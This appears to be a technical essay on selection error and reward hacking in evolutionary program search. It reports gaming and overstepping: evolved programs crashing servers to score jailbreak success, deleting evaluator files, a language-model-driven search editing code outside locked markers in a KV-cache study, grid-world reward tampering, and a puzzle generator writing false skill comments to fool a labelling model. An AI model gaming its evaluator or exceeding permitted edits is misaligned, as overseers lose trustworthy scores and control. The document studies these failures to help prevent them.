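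Li and colleagues applied this principle to candidates that take a lot of computation to evaluate. They trained every algorithm briefly with one seed, the promising ones for longer with two, and five finalists for a full run with three. For 230 candidates, this took about 87 hours of processor time instead of an estimated 1,330. However, they chose the winner from the finalists by its three-seed score and reported that same score in the results table, so it still contains some selection error.

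Re-evaluating a parent can also make the search worse. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) noted that measuring the parent again each time should smooth out noise but takes more computation, and that nobody had yet established how useful it was. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) then proved that, on a simple test problem, a search that keeps the parent's first score can do much better than one that re-evaluates it. A parent with an unlucky new score can be replaced by a worse child, and close to the optimum most children are worse. In that analysis, the new score replaces the old one. The risk is smaller when the evaluator adds new episodes to a running average, because one bad batch has little effect on an average over many episodes.

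Racing methods adjust the number of episodes each program gets as results come in. All programs run a few episodes, the evaluator puts an interval around each average, and a program drops out when its interval falls entirely below the leader's. This can save many episodes because large differences show up quickly. With s = 100, two programs whose true fitness differs by 100 points need about eight episodes each for the difference to reach two standard deviations, while programs 10 points apart need about 800. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) cites a 2009 paper by Heidrich-Meisner and Igel on two such races for evolved policies, the Hoeffding race and the Bernstein race.

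The Hoeffding race needs only the range of possible rewards. If rewards span R points, then after n episodes the true mean lies within R√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For a lander with rewards between −300 and 300, 100 episodes and δ = 0.05, the interval is ±81 points, which is too wide to tell good landers apart. The Bernstein race also uses the observed variance, and its intervals become narrower than Hoeffding's after enough episodes if rewards usually vary much less than their range allows.

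Archives can use a simpler contest. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) describes a method by Justesen and colleagues in which a challenger takes an elite's cell only if it still scores higher after being evaluated as many times as the elite. Each failed challenge also triggers another evaluation of the elite, so an elite that survives many challenges has a well-measured score.

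These methods reduce the selection error but never fully remove it from the score used to pick the winner. To get an unbiased score, the designer needs to test the chosen program on held-out episodes and use those episodes only once. If the designer instead runs ten equally good finalists on 100 held-out episodes each and reports the best score, it will be about 15 points too high at s = 100. The same bias builds up more slowly when a team looks at the held-out score, changes the search and repeats the test.

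To see how much a small final test helps, Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions. The test used a tenth of the resources that the search did. It removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the gain's typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

Statistics were less useful for improving the search itself. One rule chose a candidate on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Over complete runs, this rule scored 1.6 points lower than always accepting the highest-scoring candidate, a difference within the margin of error. On one task, stricter significance tests missed much of the available gain because they rejected real improvements along with false ones.

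### AlphaEvolve and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind encountered both selection luck and an exploit when it used AlphaEvolve on a safety system for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for better activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state, to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The search began with a standard design and tried about 2,500 alternatives, ranking them by a weighted error rate on validation data.

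Test results improved, but by less than the search scores suggested. In the final comparison, which weighted the errors differently, test error fell from 3.53% for the starting design to 2.53% for the best evolved one. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early drop in the search error came from "climbing randomness". A probe's training starts from random values, and some happen to suit the metric. So they trained each candidate from several random starts. They also simulated a simplified search to judge whether reducing the noise further was worth the computing time.

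Luck does not explain the whole shortfall. The test data was deliberately made different from the validation data, with changes such as hiding attacks in very long documents, so some loss was likely even without selection error. However, the search scores used some long-document data otherwise reserved for testing, which may have inflated the evolved designs' test results.

A separate comparison in the same paper fits the formula with τ well. For each probe design, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies from different random starts and kept the one with the lowest validation error. For the median design, this lowered the test loss by only 0.003 compared with a typical copy, whereas switching from the simplest design to the best lowered it by 0.039. Choosing between designs helped more because they differed a lot in true quality, while much of the apparent difference between copies did not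 persist on the test data.

The exploit arose in another part of the project, where the team used AlphaEvolve to evolve prompts for a model that writes jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get a harmful answer past a system's safeguards. In early runs the evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so selection kept some prompts that led to jailbreaks long enough to crash the servers. Kramár and colleagues describe this as unintentional reward hacking, and they mitigated it by counting a missing response as a failure. More episodes, fresh seeds or a held-out test would not have lowered these prompts' scores, because an input long enough to crash a server will usually crash it again.

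## How can a policy earn reward without doing the task?

A control policy can earn reward without doing the task by exploiting a specification gap, where the reward function rewards something other than the task, or an implementation gap, where a fault in the simulation lets an impossible manoeuvre succeed. The evaluator that rewarded the server-crashing jailbreak prompts had a specification gap, because it applied its rule correctly but the rule was wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected machine behaviour, uses the same division because it usually shows what needs to be fixed. It also notes that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment define the task together.

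### Rewards that pay for something else

Sims (1994), in *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, changing both their bodies and the small neural networks that drove their joints. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes the first attempts to evolve walking. Fitness was a creature's average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and the search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Some somersaulted as they fell and travelled further.

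When fitness is average speed, a taller creature can score higher just by falling over. A rigid column of height h that topples moves its centre sideways by about h/2, so over ten seconds it averages a speed of about h/20. Doubling the height doubles the fitness, even if the creature never moves a leg. The problem was easy to see once the creatures moved. Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before scoring began, which used up the potential energy of its starting pose. After this and some repairs to the simulator, the searches produced creatures that walked, swam and jumped.

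Peter Krcah later evolved similar creatures to jump, with each creature's fitness equal to the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Typical creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but the search occasionally produced a motionless tower. If the centre of gravity is halfway up the body, a typical jumper raises it to 7.5 + 7 = 14.5 cm, and a tower 29 cm tall earns the same fitness without moving.

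Krcah then changed the fitness to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower gains nothing on this measure. The next results showed jumps nearly ten times as high. Watching them, Krcah saw that the best creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung up. A pole that turns over can lift its foot by roughly its own length, so the new fitness still rewarded tall bodies.

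The computer game NetHack is an example from outside evolutionary search. To win, a player must descend through about 50 dungeon levels, take an amulet and carry it back to the surface. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest that ranked entries by number of wins, then by median game score, then by mean score. No entry won a game, so the median score decided the ranking. The score rewards killing monsters and collecting gold as well as going deeper. Several entries stayed on the top levels, where weak characters met fewer dangerous monsters, and many of their characters starved there.

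The organisers noticed this when they plotted how often each entry reached each level. The best entry had a median score of 5,300, whereas human players who win score 6.98 million on average. The contest ended without a patch, and Hambro and colleagues suggested that future contests reward specific achievements instead.

The entries were hand-written programs, neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and mixtures of the two. Dharna and colleagues say they learned to camp on early levels, but Hambro and colleagues call this restriction intentional in some entries, which means contestants built it in. The case therefore shows which behaviour the score rewards, but not how often an evolutionary search would find it.

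The organisers knew the score's weakness when they chose it. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the software, warned that experts can win with a very low score but defended the score as a sensible measure of gradual progress. Wins are too rare to guide a beginner. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still uses the score as the reward but measures progress through the game separately.

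### Faults in the simulated world

The swimming creatures exploited a different flaw in the simulator, which used Euler's method and so assumed that speeds and forces stay constant during each time step. This works for slow movements but adds energy to fast ones. If a body part vibrates like a mass on a spring with angular frequency ω, each step of length Δt multiplies its energy by 1 + (ωΔt)². Over 100 steps, the energy grows by about 1% at ωΔt = 0.01 and to 2.7 times its initial value at ωΔt = 0.1. The search kept creatures that swam very fast by rapidly twitching small body parts. Sims concluded that evolving creatures will inevitably exploit any such energy leak, even one caused by rounding.

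When an aircraft lands on a carrier, it hooks a cable attached to two drums. In a 1997 experiment, Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the braking pressure on those drums. Fitness favoured stopping the aircraft with little stress on the airframe, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected good programs to take many generations to evolve, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

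That speed made Feldt suspicious. The evolutionary algorithm seemed to have no bugs, so Feldt examined the simulator. Very hard braking had produced a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored value had rolled over to zero. (An unsigned 16-bit number does this when a program adds 1 to 65,535.) The evaluator scored zero force as a perfectly gentle stop, so some extremely violent landings received perfect scores. The episode led Feldt to propose using evolutionary search to find software faults. Lehman and colleagues do not say how the programs performed after any repair.

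The most striking score came from a neural network in *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), which used an evolution strategy to train networks with 1.7 million weights to play Atari games. In each round, the method made 798 copies of the network with random changes to the weights, played one episode with each, and moved the weights towards an average of the 50 best. Fitness was the game's own score.

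In Q*bert, where the player hops between platforms, the method found two faults. One policy lured an enemy into jumping off the edge with it. The game awarded points for the kill without taking a life, so the policy could repeat the trick until time ran out. Another policy finished the first level in a way that stopped the game from moving on to the second. The platforms blinked and the policy kept scoring, which raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The researchers identified both tricks by watching the games, and nobody patched the faults. Even the original developers had not known about the second trick.

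The run that found the second fault averaged 263,242 points over 30 test episodes, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The exploit failed in 22 of those episodes and their scores were low, so the average does not represent them. The test episodes had different random openings but ran on the same faulty game, so they did not expose the exploit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues present the discovery as a strength of their method. That is true if the aim is to find the highest score the game will register, but not if the score is meant to measure skill at Q*bert.

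A simulator can also be a neural network trained to imitate a game, and then its prediction errors are faults too. Dharna and colleagues recount how Ha and Schmidhuber used an evolution strategy to train a small neural controller inside an imitation of the shooting game *Doom*. The controller moved in ways that stopped the imitated monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Policies of this kind fail in the real game. (Noise added to the simulator can make such tricks less reliable.)

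### Why does search find shortcuts?

Lehman and colleagues argue that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than doing the task. For example, walking requires a lot of coordination between joints that falling over doesn't need. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs to faulty programs, tested a sorting program by checking whether its output was in order. The search returned a program that always output an empty list. This takes only one line of code and passes the test because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

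Simple solutions also tend to occupy more of the search space, because many settings produce them. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici measured this effect with two-wheeled robots whose light sensors controlled their wheel speeds. In the textbook solution, the robot steers gently towards the light, which requires a delicate balance between the connection weights. Most evolved robots instead spun towards the light or approached it in another unusual way, and a very large range of weights produced spinning. This was not an exploit, because the robots reached the light and spinning coped better with high speeds. But the same effect would favour an exploit that many settings could produce.

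Suppose 1 in 100 possible programs uses an exploit and 1 in 10,000 does the task properly. A search that draws 200 programs at random has an 87% chance of including an exploit and a 2% chance of including a proper solution. Selection then fills the population with programs descended from the exploit, and a later program that does only part of the task has to compete with their scores.

Real searches build on earlier programs, so it also matters whether each small edit raises the score. A slightly taller tower scores slightly more than its parent, but a creature that takes half a step and collapses may score less than a tower that falls.

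When a language model is the mutation operator, the search depends on how likely the model is to write each type of program. A model trained on human code may write a conventional braking rule far more often than a meaningless one, which would favour the intended solution. But it may also reproduce tricks from the code it was trained on. The evolved cases above all predate such operators, so we cannot tell from them which effect is stronger.

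### When can a proxy never mislead?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected total under another. The two functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If one function is the proxy and the other is the true reward, increasing the proxy can lower the true reward. A tie in either function does not count as such a reversal.

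In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy reward that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe, because it never reverses the owner's ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

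The lander's reward fails this test if the designer cares most about avoiding crashes, because saving a little fuel can outweigh crashing more often.

Skalse and colleagues prove that safe proxies almost never exist when policies can act at random. Suppose two rewards agree on which lander is best and which is worst. If a policy picks between these two at random at the start of each episode, its expected reward rises linearly with the probability of picking the best. Suppose a third lander matches the policy that picks the best 40% of the time under one reward, but the policy that picks it 60% of the time under the other. A policy that picks the best 50% of the time then beats the third lander under the first reward and loses to it under the second, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

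Such reversals occur unless every lander equals the same mixture under both rewards, which means the rewards rank all policies identically, or one reward gives every policy the same total and so provides no guidance. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose each action at random. It still holds if the set contains only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

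A search over deterministic programs of limited length has only finitely many candidates. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues prove that, unless all the candidates behave alike, every true reward has at least one useful proxy that ranks them differently but never reverses a pair. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies tie, just before they would swap places. The resulting proxy may therefore differ from the true reward by little more than that tie. The theorem does not guarantee that the proxy a designer has actually written avoids reversals.

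This definition applies directly to program search because it assumes nothing about how the search gets from one policy to another. It is also very strict, since a single reversed pair of programs makes a proxy hackable even if no search would ever encounter them. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers the definition too restrictive and compares policies with a reference policy instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this alternative, under which a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy but the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference does. For a lander, the reference could be an existing hand-written controller, which makes the test more practical. But the test concerns the best possible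 policy for the proxy, which an evolutionary search usually stops before reaching.

### Why can more optimisation lower the true reward?

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically how the true reward can rise at first and then fall. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its expected reward is the sum of each frequency times its corresponding reward. The possible lists of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Optimising a reward means moving through the solid as far as possible in its direction.

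A simplified version of the robot that makes messes to clean them shows what happens at a face. Let x be the amount of the original mess the robot cleans, at most 1, and let y be the amount of new mess it makes and then cleans, at most 3. The proxy is the total amount cleaned, x + y. The true reward is x − y/2, because making new messes is a nuisance.

Starting from zero, the proxy rises fastest if x and y grow equally. The true reward rises with it until x = 1 and y = 1, where the proxy is 2 and the true reward is 0.5. The robot then has no original mess left to clean, so only y can still grow, which raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. At x = 1 and y = 3, the proxy is 4 and the true reward is −0.5.

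If the angle between the directions of the measured reward and the true reward is less than 90°, optimizing the measured reward generally improves both at first. When the optimization path meets a face of the feasible region, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. Each further face forces another turn, which carries the same risk. The true reward is less likely to fall when the angle between the two reward directions is smaller.

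Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. They generated random true rewards, blended each with another random reward to make proxies at various distances from it, and optimised every proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward eventually fell as the proxy rose. This figure is not an estimate of how often an engineer's fitness function will fail, because it counts drops of any size and a designer would not choose rewards at random.

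Their remedy is to stop early. The designer chooses an angle θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Before each step, the rule divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance that the policy's frequencies would move. The optimiser stops when

gain in proxy / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy vector

The length and the angle exclude any component of the rewards that no policy change can affect. For the cleaning robot, θ is 71.6° and the proxy vector has length √2, so the threshold is 1.34. The first stretch gains 1.41 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold. Along the face the gain drops to 1, which is below it, so the rule stops the robot at x = 1 and y = 1, just before the true reward starts to fall.

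The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ might fall, even if the actual true reward would have kept rising. If θ is too small, the rule may offer no protection.

### Does this apply to a search over programs?

Lehman asked whether gradient-free methods raise different safety problems from the rest of machine learning, and left the question open. Part of the answer is that the solid and the two directions also exist for evolved programs, because a program still visits states and takes actions with certain frequencies, and its episode reward is still a sum over steps.

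Karwowski and colleagues' account of the optimiser's path does not apply to program search, because it assumes an optimiser that roughly follows the steepest climb, whereas program search jumps. Changing one sign in a braking rule can move a lander from one side of the solid to the other, so the true reward may fall without rising first. Feldt's exploit appeared almost immediately, so there was no long period of real improvement for early stopping to preserve.

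The inequality behind the stopping rule holds for any two policies, however far apart, so it might also be useful in program search, although Karwowski and colleagues did not test it there. A child program would replace its parent only if its gain in proxy reward, divided by the distance between their frequencies, reached the threshold. With exact measurements and a correct θ, the true reward could never fall from parent to child. A standard search accepts any gain, even a tiny one that comes with completely different behaviour.

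Neither condition is easy to meet. Six of a lander's eight measurements are continuous, so ten episodes give only a crude estimate of how often a policy visits each region. The angle is a bigger problem, because if a simulator fault makes one state worth a million points, that state dominates the proxy vector and pushes the angle towards 90°. The correct threshold would reject almost every ordinary improvement. A designer who did not know about the fault would choose a much smaller angle, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

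### Can designers patch each loophole?

When a program exploits the fitness function, experimenters usually try to fix the function. Lehman describes a routine in which an intuitive fitness function produces a surprising result that makes sense only in hindsight, the experimenter patches the function, and the next search may produce a different exploit that needs another patch. In simulation, this takes little more than time.

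Fixing the bug that a policy exploits sometimes works. In the video game *NERO*, evolving robots used a bug in the game engine to climb vertical walls with a special wiggle. After the developers fixed it, the robots walked around the walls. In other projects, one fix can lead to another problem. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

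Policies trained by reinforcement learning show the same pattern. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders picked up a wall to hide behind and ran away across an endless plain. The researchers enclosed the area with walls and added a penalty for leaving it. This stopped the hiders from running away, but they later pushed the seekers' ramps out through the enclosing walls, and seekers rode on top of boxes to get into the hiders' shelters.

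A patch lowers the score of one known exploit, and the search then returns whatever program scores highest under the new rules. If that program behaves well, the designer has learned only that this search did not end in an exploit. A longer search, a larger population or a better mutation operator might still find one, so Dharna and colleagues advise that new objectives "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation".

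Patching an exploit also depends on noticing it. Krcah's jumps were ten times too high, and Feldt's programs succeeded suspiciously early, but in experiments on the strategy game *StarCraft II*, rising rewards looked like normal progress. The researchers realised only when they watched the games that their units were leaving the area the trained policies controlled, so that the game's built-in software fought for them. A fault that earned a lander five extra points would be even harder to spot, because a slightly better engine rule could earn the same amount.

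Nobody knows how common these failures are. Lehman points out that they happen while researchers are still preparing an experiment and can look like the researchers' own mistakes, so they rarely appear in publications. The collections are not representative. Lehman and colleagues picked their 32 stories from 90 submissions as "greatest hits", which favours dramatic exploits over small ones. The collections also leave out searches in which nothing went wrong or the first patch was enough. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to publish every fitness function they tried, how many searches they ran with each and why they replaced it.

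## What happens when evolved code can affect its own scoring?

If evolved code can affect its own scoring, the search may keep programs that raise their scores without behaving better. A candidate program usually runs on the same computer as the evaluator, and often in the same process. It may return something the evaluator doesn't check, alter data the evaluator uses later, or delete a file. In the best-documented case, a small error happened to raise the score, and selection kept it.

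### What can a candidate program reach?

A neural network that flies the lander is a set of numbers that the evaluator uses to calculate actions, so it can affect its score only through those actions. An evolved Python policy is code. Before returning an action, it can do anything the evaluator's process has permission to do, unless the designer isolates it.

Evolved code can change its own score with a single harmless-looking line. Suppose a home-made lander simulator gives the policy the same array of measurements that it later uses to calculate the reward. A mutation that rescales the measurements with `obs = obs / 10` creates a new array and leaves the simulator's array unchanged. But `obs /= 10` overwrites the simulator's array, so the simulator calculates the reward as if the craft were ten times closer to the pad and moving at a tenth of its speed. If the mutation also rescaled the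 policy's thresholds, the craft would fly as before. Researchers caught many of the exploits in simulated worlds by watching the creatures or the games, but they would see nothing unusual in this craft's flight.

### GenProg and the deleted files

GenProg, a program-repair system from 2009, makes random edits to a faulty program, runs each variant on a set of tests, and uses the number of tests the variant passes as its fitness. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) regard it mainly as proof that a search could automatically produce useful patches for non-trivial bugs.

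In some of GenProg's failures, the evaluator worked as designed but the tests required too little. One was the empty list that passed as sorted output. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) describes another, in a web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data such as forms. The team supplied five tests, such as fetching a page, and GenProg closed the hole by removing support for POST requests altogether. When the team added a sixth test, GenProg found a good repair.

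A different failure occurred when the evaluator compared each program's output with correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, but Lehman and colleagues report that they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted the text files when it ran. The comparison code gave full marks when the files were missing, so that program and all the others received perfect scores.

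The Q*bert exploit raised only the score of the policy that performed it, but here one program changed the evaluator for the others as well. Selection could not favour that program over the others, because they all had the same score, and removing it from the population would not have restored the files. If the scores of unrelated programs rise all at once, the evaluator may be damaged, because a genuine improvement starts with one program and spreads through its descendants.

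GenProg also exploited a mismatch between two pieces of test code. When a Unix program ends, the operating system returns a single number that combines the program's exit code with the signal that killed it, if any. Code that extracts only the exit code will read 0, which usually means success, for a program that crashed. According to Weimer, GenProg's test code and that of the programming language PHP unpacked this number differently, and GenProg's repair was a program that always crashed. The jailbreak prompts that brought down servers in the Gemini project scored well for a similar reason. In another project, the evaluator limited processor time to stop programs that never finished, but some variants slept forever, which uses almost no processor time.

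Some side effects were not exploits. Weimer's list includes variants that used up the computer's memory, which led Linux to kill GenProg. Others sent developers so much email that Amazon's cloud service warned the team about spam. Selection for high scores does not explain these variants, because killing the search does not raise a program's score. Random edits can evidently affect systems well outside the evaluator without any reward, and selection then preserves the few effects that happen to raise a score. In the cases Lehman and colleagues describe, the researchers eventually obtained properly repaired programs by correcting the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

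### Five missing characters

A recent case shows how small the error can be. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that manage a language model's memory. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) to reuse while writing its reply. For long prompts, these results can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy decides which tokens' results to discard before the reply begins. It is a policy in the same sense as the lander's, but it acts once, after the prompt is complete, instead of many times a second. Its fitness is a test score instead of an average episode reward.

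The test was RULER, a set of 13 tasks such as finding a sentence hidden in a long text. With its full memory, the language model Llama 3.1 8B scored 95.7. When hand-designed policies discarded 88% of the tokens, it scored between 42.2 and 70.6.

Each evolved program contained two functions. One gave every token a score for importance, and the other returned the positions of the k most important tokens, where k was the number the policy was allowed to keep. The second function should have ended with the first of these lines, but after a mutation it ended with the second:

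```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)
```

The function `np.argpartition` rearranges the positions of all the tokens so that the k highest-scoring ones come last. The slice `[-k:]` then keeps only the last k entries. Suppose five tokens, numbered from 0 to 4, have scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, and k is 2. The rearranged positions might be 2, 0, 4, 3, 1. The function then returns 3 and 1, the positions of the two highest scores, but would return all five positions without the slice.

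For a 4,096-token prompt and an 88% reduction, the correct line returns 491 positions and the faulty line returns 4,096. The surrounding code did not check the list's length, and the evaluator checked only the test score. The faulty policy discarded nothing, so the language model answered about as well as with its full memory.

Two of four runs, each 500 iterations long, ended with such a policy. Both scored 95.6, which Poudel and colleagues found suspiciously close to 95.7. They checked the policies, found that both kept every token, and restored the slice. One policy then scored 68.2, about as good as the better hand-designed methods, and the other scored 27.0, worse than all of them.

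The faulty line had hidden this 41-point difference. When a policy keeps every token, its importance scores don't affect the result, so selection can no longer favor mutations that improve the scoring rule, and the rest of the run is largely wasted.

The evaluator first checked that a program could run, then tested it on a small part of RULER. A program needed at least 45 points to go on to a larger test, and only 30–40% of working programs scored that high. These filters could not stop a policy that kept everything, because they measured accuracy, and a policy that discards nothing can easily be accurate.

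Nothing in the paper shows that the language model meant to get around the limit, and an accident is enough to explain the result. If, hypothetically, a model dropped the slice in one edit out of 500, a run of 500 edits would have a 63% chance of including the error at least once. One occurrence was enough because no policy that obeyed the limit came close to 95.6. The best one, which the team developed by repeatedly redesigning the search, scored 84.6 at the same reduction.

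### Why did locked code change?

For a longer run of 1,500 iterations, Poudel and colleagues placed the selection function outside the part of the file meant for editing. Two comment lines, `EVOLVE-BLOCK-START` and `EVOLVE-BLOCK-END`, marked that part, and a note in the file explained their purpose.

By iteration 1073, the run had produced a legitimate policy that discarded 83% of the tokens and scored 90.7, within about half a point of the team's best policy at that setting. At iteration 1264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it as the search's best, but the slice was missing again, this time from the function that was supposed to be locked. Poudel and colleagues discarded this program and reported the one from iteration 1073. Two companion runs stalled early, so this single example cannot show how often a long search would follow the same course.

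The markers failed because nothing enforced them. They were comments, which Python ignores, so only OpenEvolve, which ran the search, could have enforced them. In OpenEvolve, the language model proposes an edit by quoting a passage of the program and writing a replacement. The version used in this study searched the whole file for the passage and replaced it without checking that it lay between the markers.

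It is less clear whether the language model's prompt included the limit. Poudel and colleagues state in their account of the failure that OpenEvolve's default prompt never mentions the markers, so the model had no information that any code was off limits. Elsewhere they describe a prompt that asks for changes to the marked region. The model went beyond a stated limit only if the second description is right.

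Another edit outside the markers in the same run cut a data structure from 22 fields to five. Poudel and colleagues mention no gain in score from it. This suggests that the model followed the markers loosely in general and did not specifically target the memory limit.

They propose three fixes. About ten lines of code would make OpenEvolve reject any edit outside the markers. One more sentence in the prompt would explain the markers and warn the model that edits elsewhere will not count. The evaluator would also check for lists of the wrong length and for policies that keep everything. This last check is the most important, because it would have caught the fault in all three runs. In the two shorter runs, the faulty line was apparently in code the model was free to edit, so enforcing the markers would not have helped.

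Restricting edits also does not restrict what the code does when it runs, since code between the markers can redefine something outside them. A policy might also pass a simple length check while keeping every token, by returning a list whose length has been redefined. One AlphaEvolve user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* said that the system had created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant.

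### Can a more varied population preserve honest solutions?

The search dropped the legitimate program from iteration 1073 because it ranked below a faulty one. A search that deliberately preserves variety might keep both. The master's thesis *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation* (Nilsen, 2021) tested this idea in two small grid worlds that DeepMind designed for safety research. The searches evolved neural networks that each moved an agent one square at a time for 100 steps.

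In the first world, Rocks and Diamonds, the agent earns a point per step while a diamond is in the goal area and loses a point per step for each rock there. One switch on the floor reverses the reward for rocks, and another reverses the reward for diamonds. An agent that steps on the rock switch can earn more by pushing rocks into the goal as well. The highest possible fitness is 300, but an agent that moves only the diamond can earn at most 93.

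In the second, Tomato Watering, the agent waters dry plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns points for plants that *appear* watered. Standing on one particular square makes them all appear watered, and an agent that goes straight there and stays can earn about 54 points. Agents that other researchers trained specifically to water the plants scored around 15.

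Each world also calculates a safety score that counts only the intended result, and Nilsen hid this score from the searches. Four algorithms each ran ten times in each world, with a million evaluations per run. The table shows results for runs where Nilsen chose behaviour descriptions to suit the task, such as the final positions of the diamond and rocks.

| Algorithm | What it preserves | Rocks and Diamonds | Tomato Watering |
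|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT | High fitness, with some variety in network structure | Best safety score fell to 0 | Safety scores stayed low |
| Novelty search | Unusual behaviour, whatever its fitness | Found networks scoring 93 on safety, but some runs lost them | Kept some networks that watered plants |
| Novelty search with local competition | Unusual behaviour, and high fitness compared with similar networks | Kept a network scoring 93 on safety in all ten runs | Kept some networks that watered plants |
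| MAP-Elites | The fittest network in each cell of a grid of behaviours | Kept a network scoring 93 on safety in all ten runs | Kept some networks that watered plants |

These results show that variety can protect a good solution, but a designer who took the fittest network would still get one that used the switch. In the searches that combined variety with fitness, average fitness rose in Rocks and Diamonds while the average safety score fell, because a growing share of the population tampered with the reward. Nilsen could identify the good network only by using the hidden safety score, which a designer facing an unknown exploit does not have.

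The protection also depends on which behaviours the search treats as different. Nilsen repeated the experiments with general descriptions of behaviour that required no knowledge of the task, such as the list of 100 moves. In Rocks and Diamonds, the two algorithms that combined variety with fitness still kept good solutions in many runs. In Tomato Watering, every network from all ten runs of novelty search with local competition ended up tampering. Their lists of moves differed, but all led to the same square. The description that worked better in this world included the number of plants the agent had actually watered. Nilsen concedes that this may be unrealistically specific, and a designer who could measure that number might as well put it in the fitness function.

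Poudel and colleagues' archive had a similar weakness. OpenEvolve sorted programs by code length and by how much their code differed. Deleting five characters hardly changes either measure, so the faulty program would probably fall into the same cell as its parent and replace it. An archive sorted by the number of tokens kept would have put them in different cells.

Nilsen's experiments can show how selection affects tampering once it is available, but not how easily evolved code would find a way to tamper with a real evaluator. The agents tampered by walking to a square that the designers had put there, and the networks had no access to the code that scored them. In Tomato Watering, tampering was easier than the task, and every algorithm that used fitness found the maximum score within 100 evaluations. NEAT had a population of 200, so it found tampering among its random starting networks,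 before any selection. In Rocks and Diamonds, tampering was harder than the task, and NEAT had reasonably good solutions early on but later replaced them with networks that tampered. The longer cache run followed this second pattern.

### Do language models make exploits more likely?

GenProg's random edits show that a search can damage its evaluator without any understanding of the code. A language model might increase the risk, because it can recognise what a test checks and write code to match. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that programs can score well by containing the expected answers, and argues that this risk is especially acute when the agents that write the programs can inspect and modify the evaluation code. If a test expects a particular ten-digit number, an agent that can open the test file can copy it, while a random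 string of ten digits has a 1 in 10 billion chance of matching.

Language models can also write exploits that work only on a reader of the code. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system by Pourcel and colleagues that generates programming puzzles. One language model writes a puzzle and its solution for a given set of skills, such as recursion or string manipulation. Another reads the code and labels the skills the puzzle requires, and these labels determine its place in an archive based on MAP-Elites. The goal is to fill the archive with puzzles for every combination of ten skills.

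In one experiment, the archive started with only three puzzles. The model writing new puzzles began to put a detailed comment above its code listing complex skills the puzzle supposedly needed, even when the code was a simple, unrelated script. The model labelling the puzzles repeated the list instead of analysing the code. Most of the archive filled up, and the system seemed to be producing a wide variety of difficult puzzles, but most of the labels were false. Pourcel and colleagues solved the problem by showing the labelling model only the code, without the first model's description.

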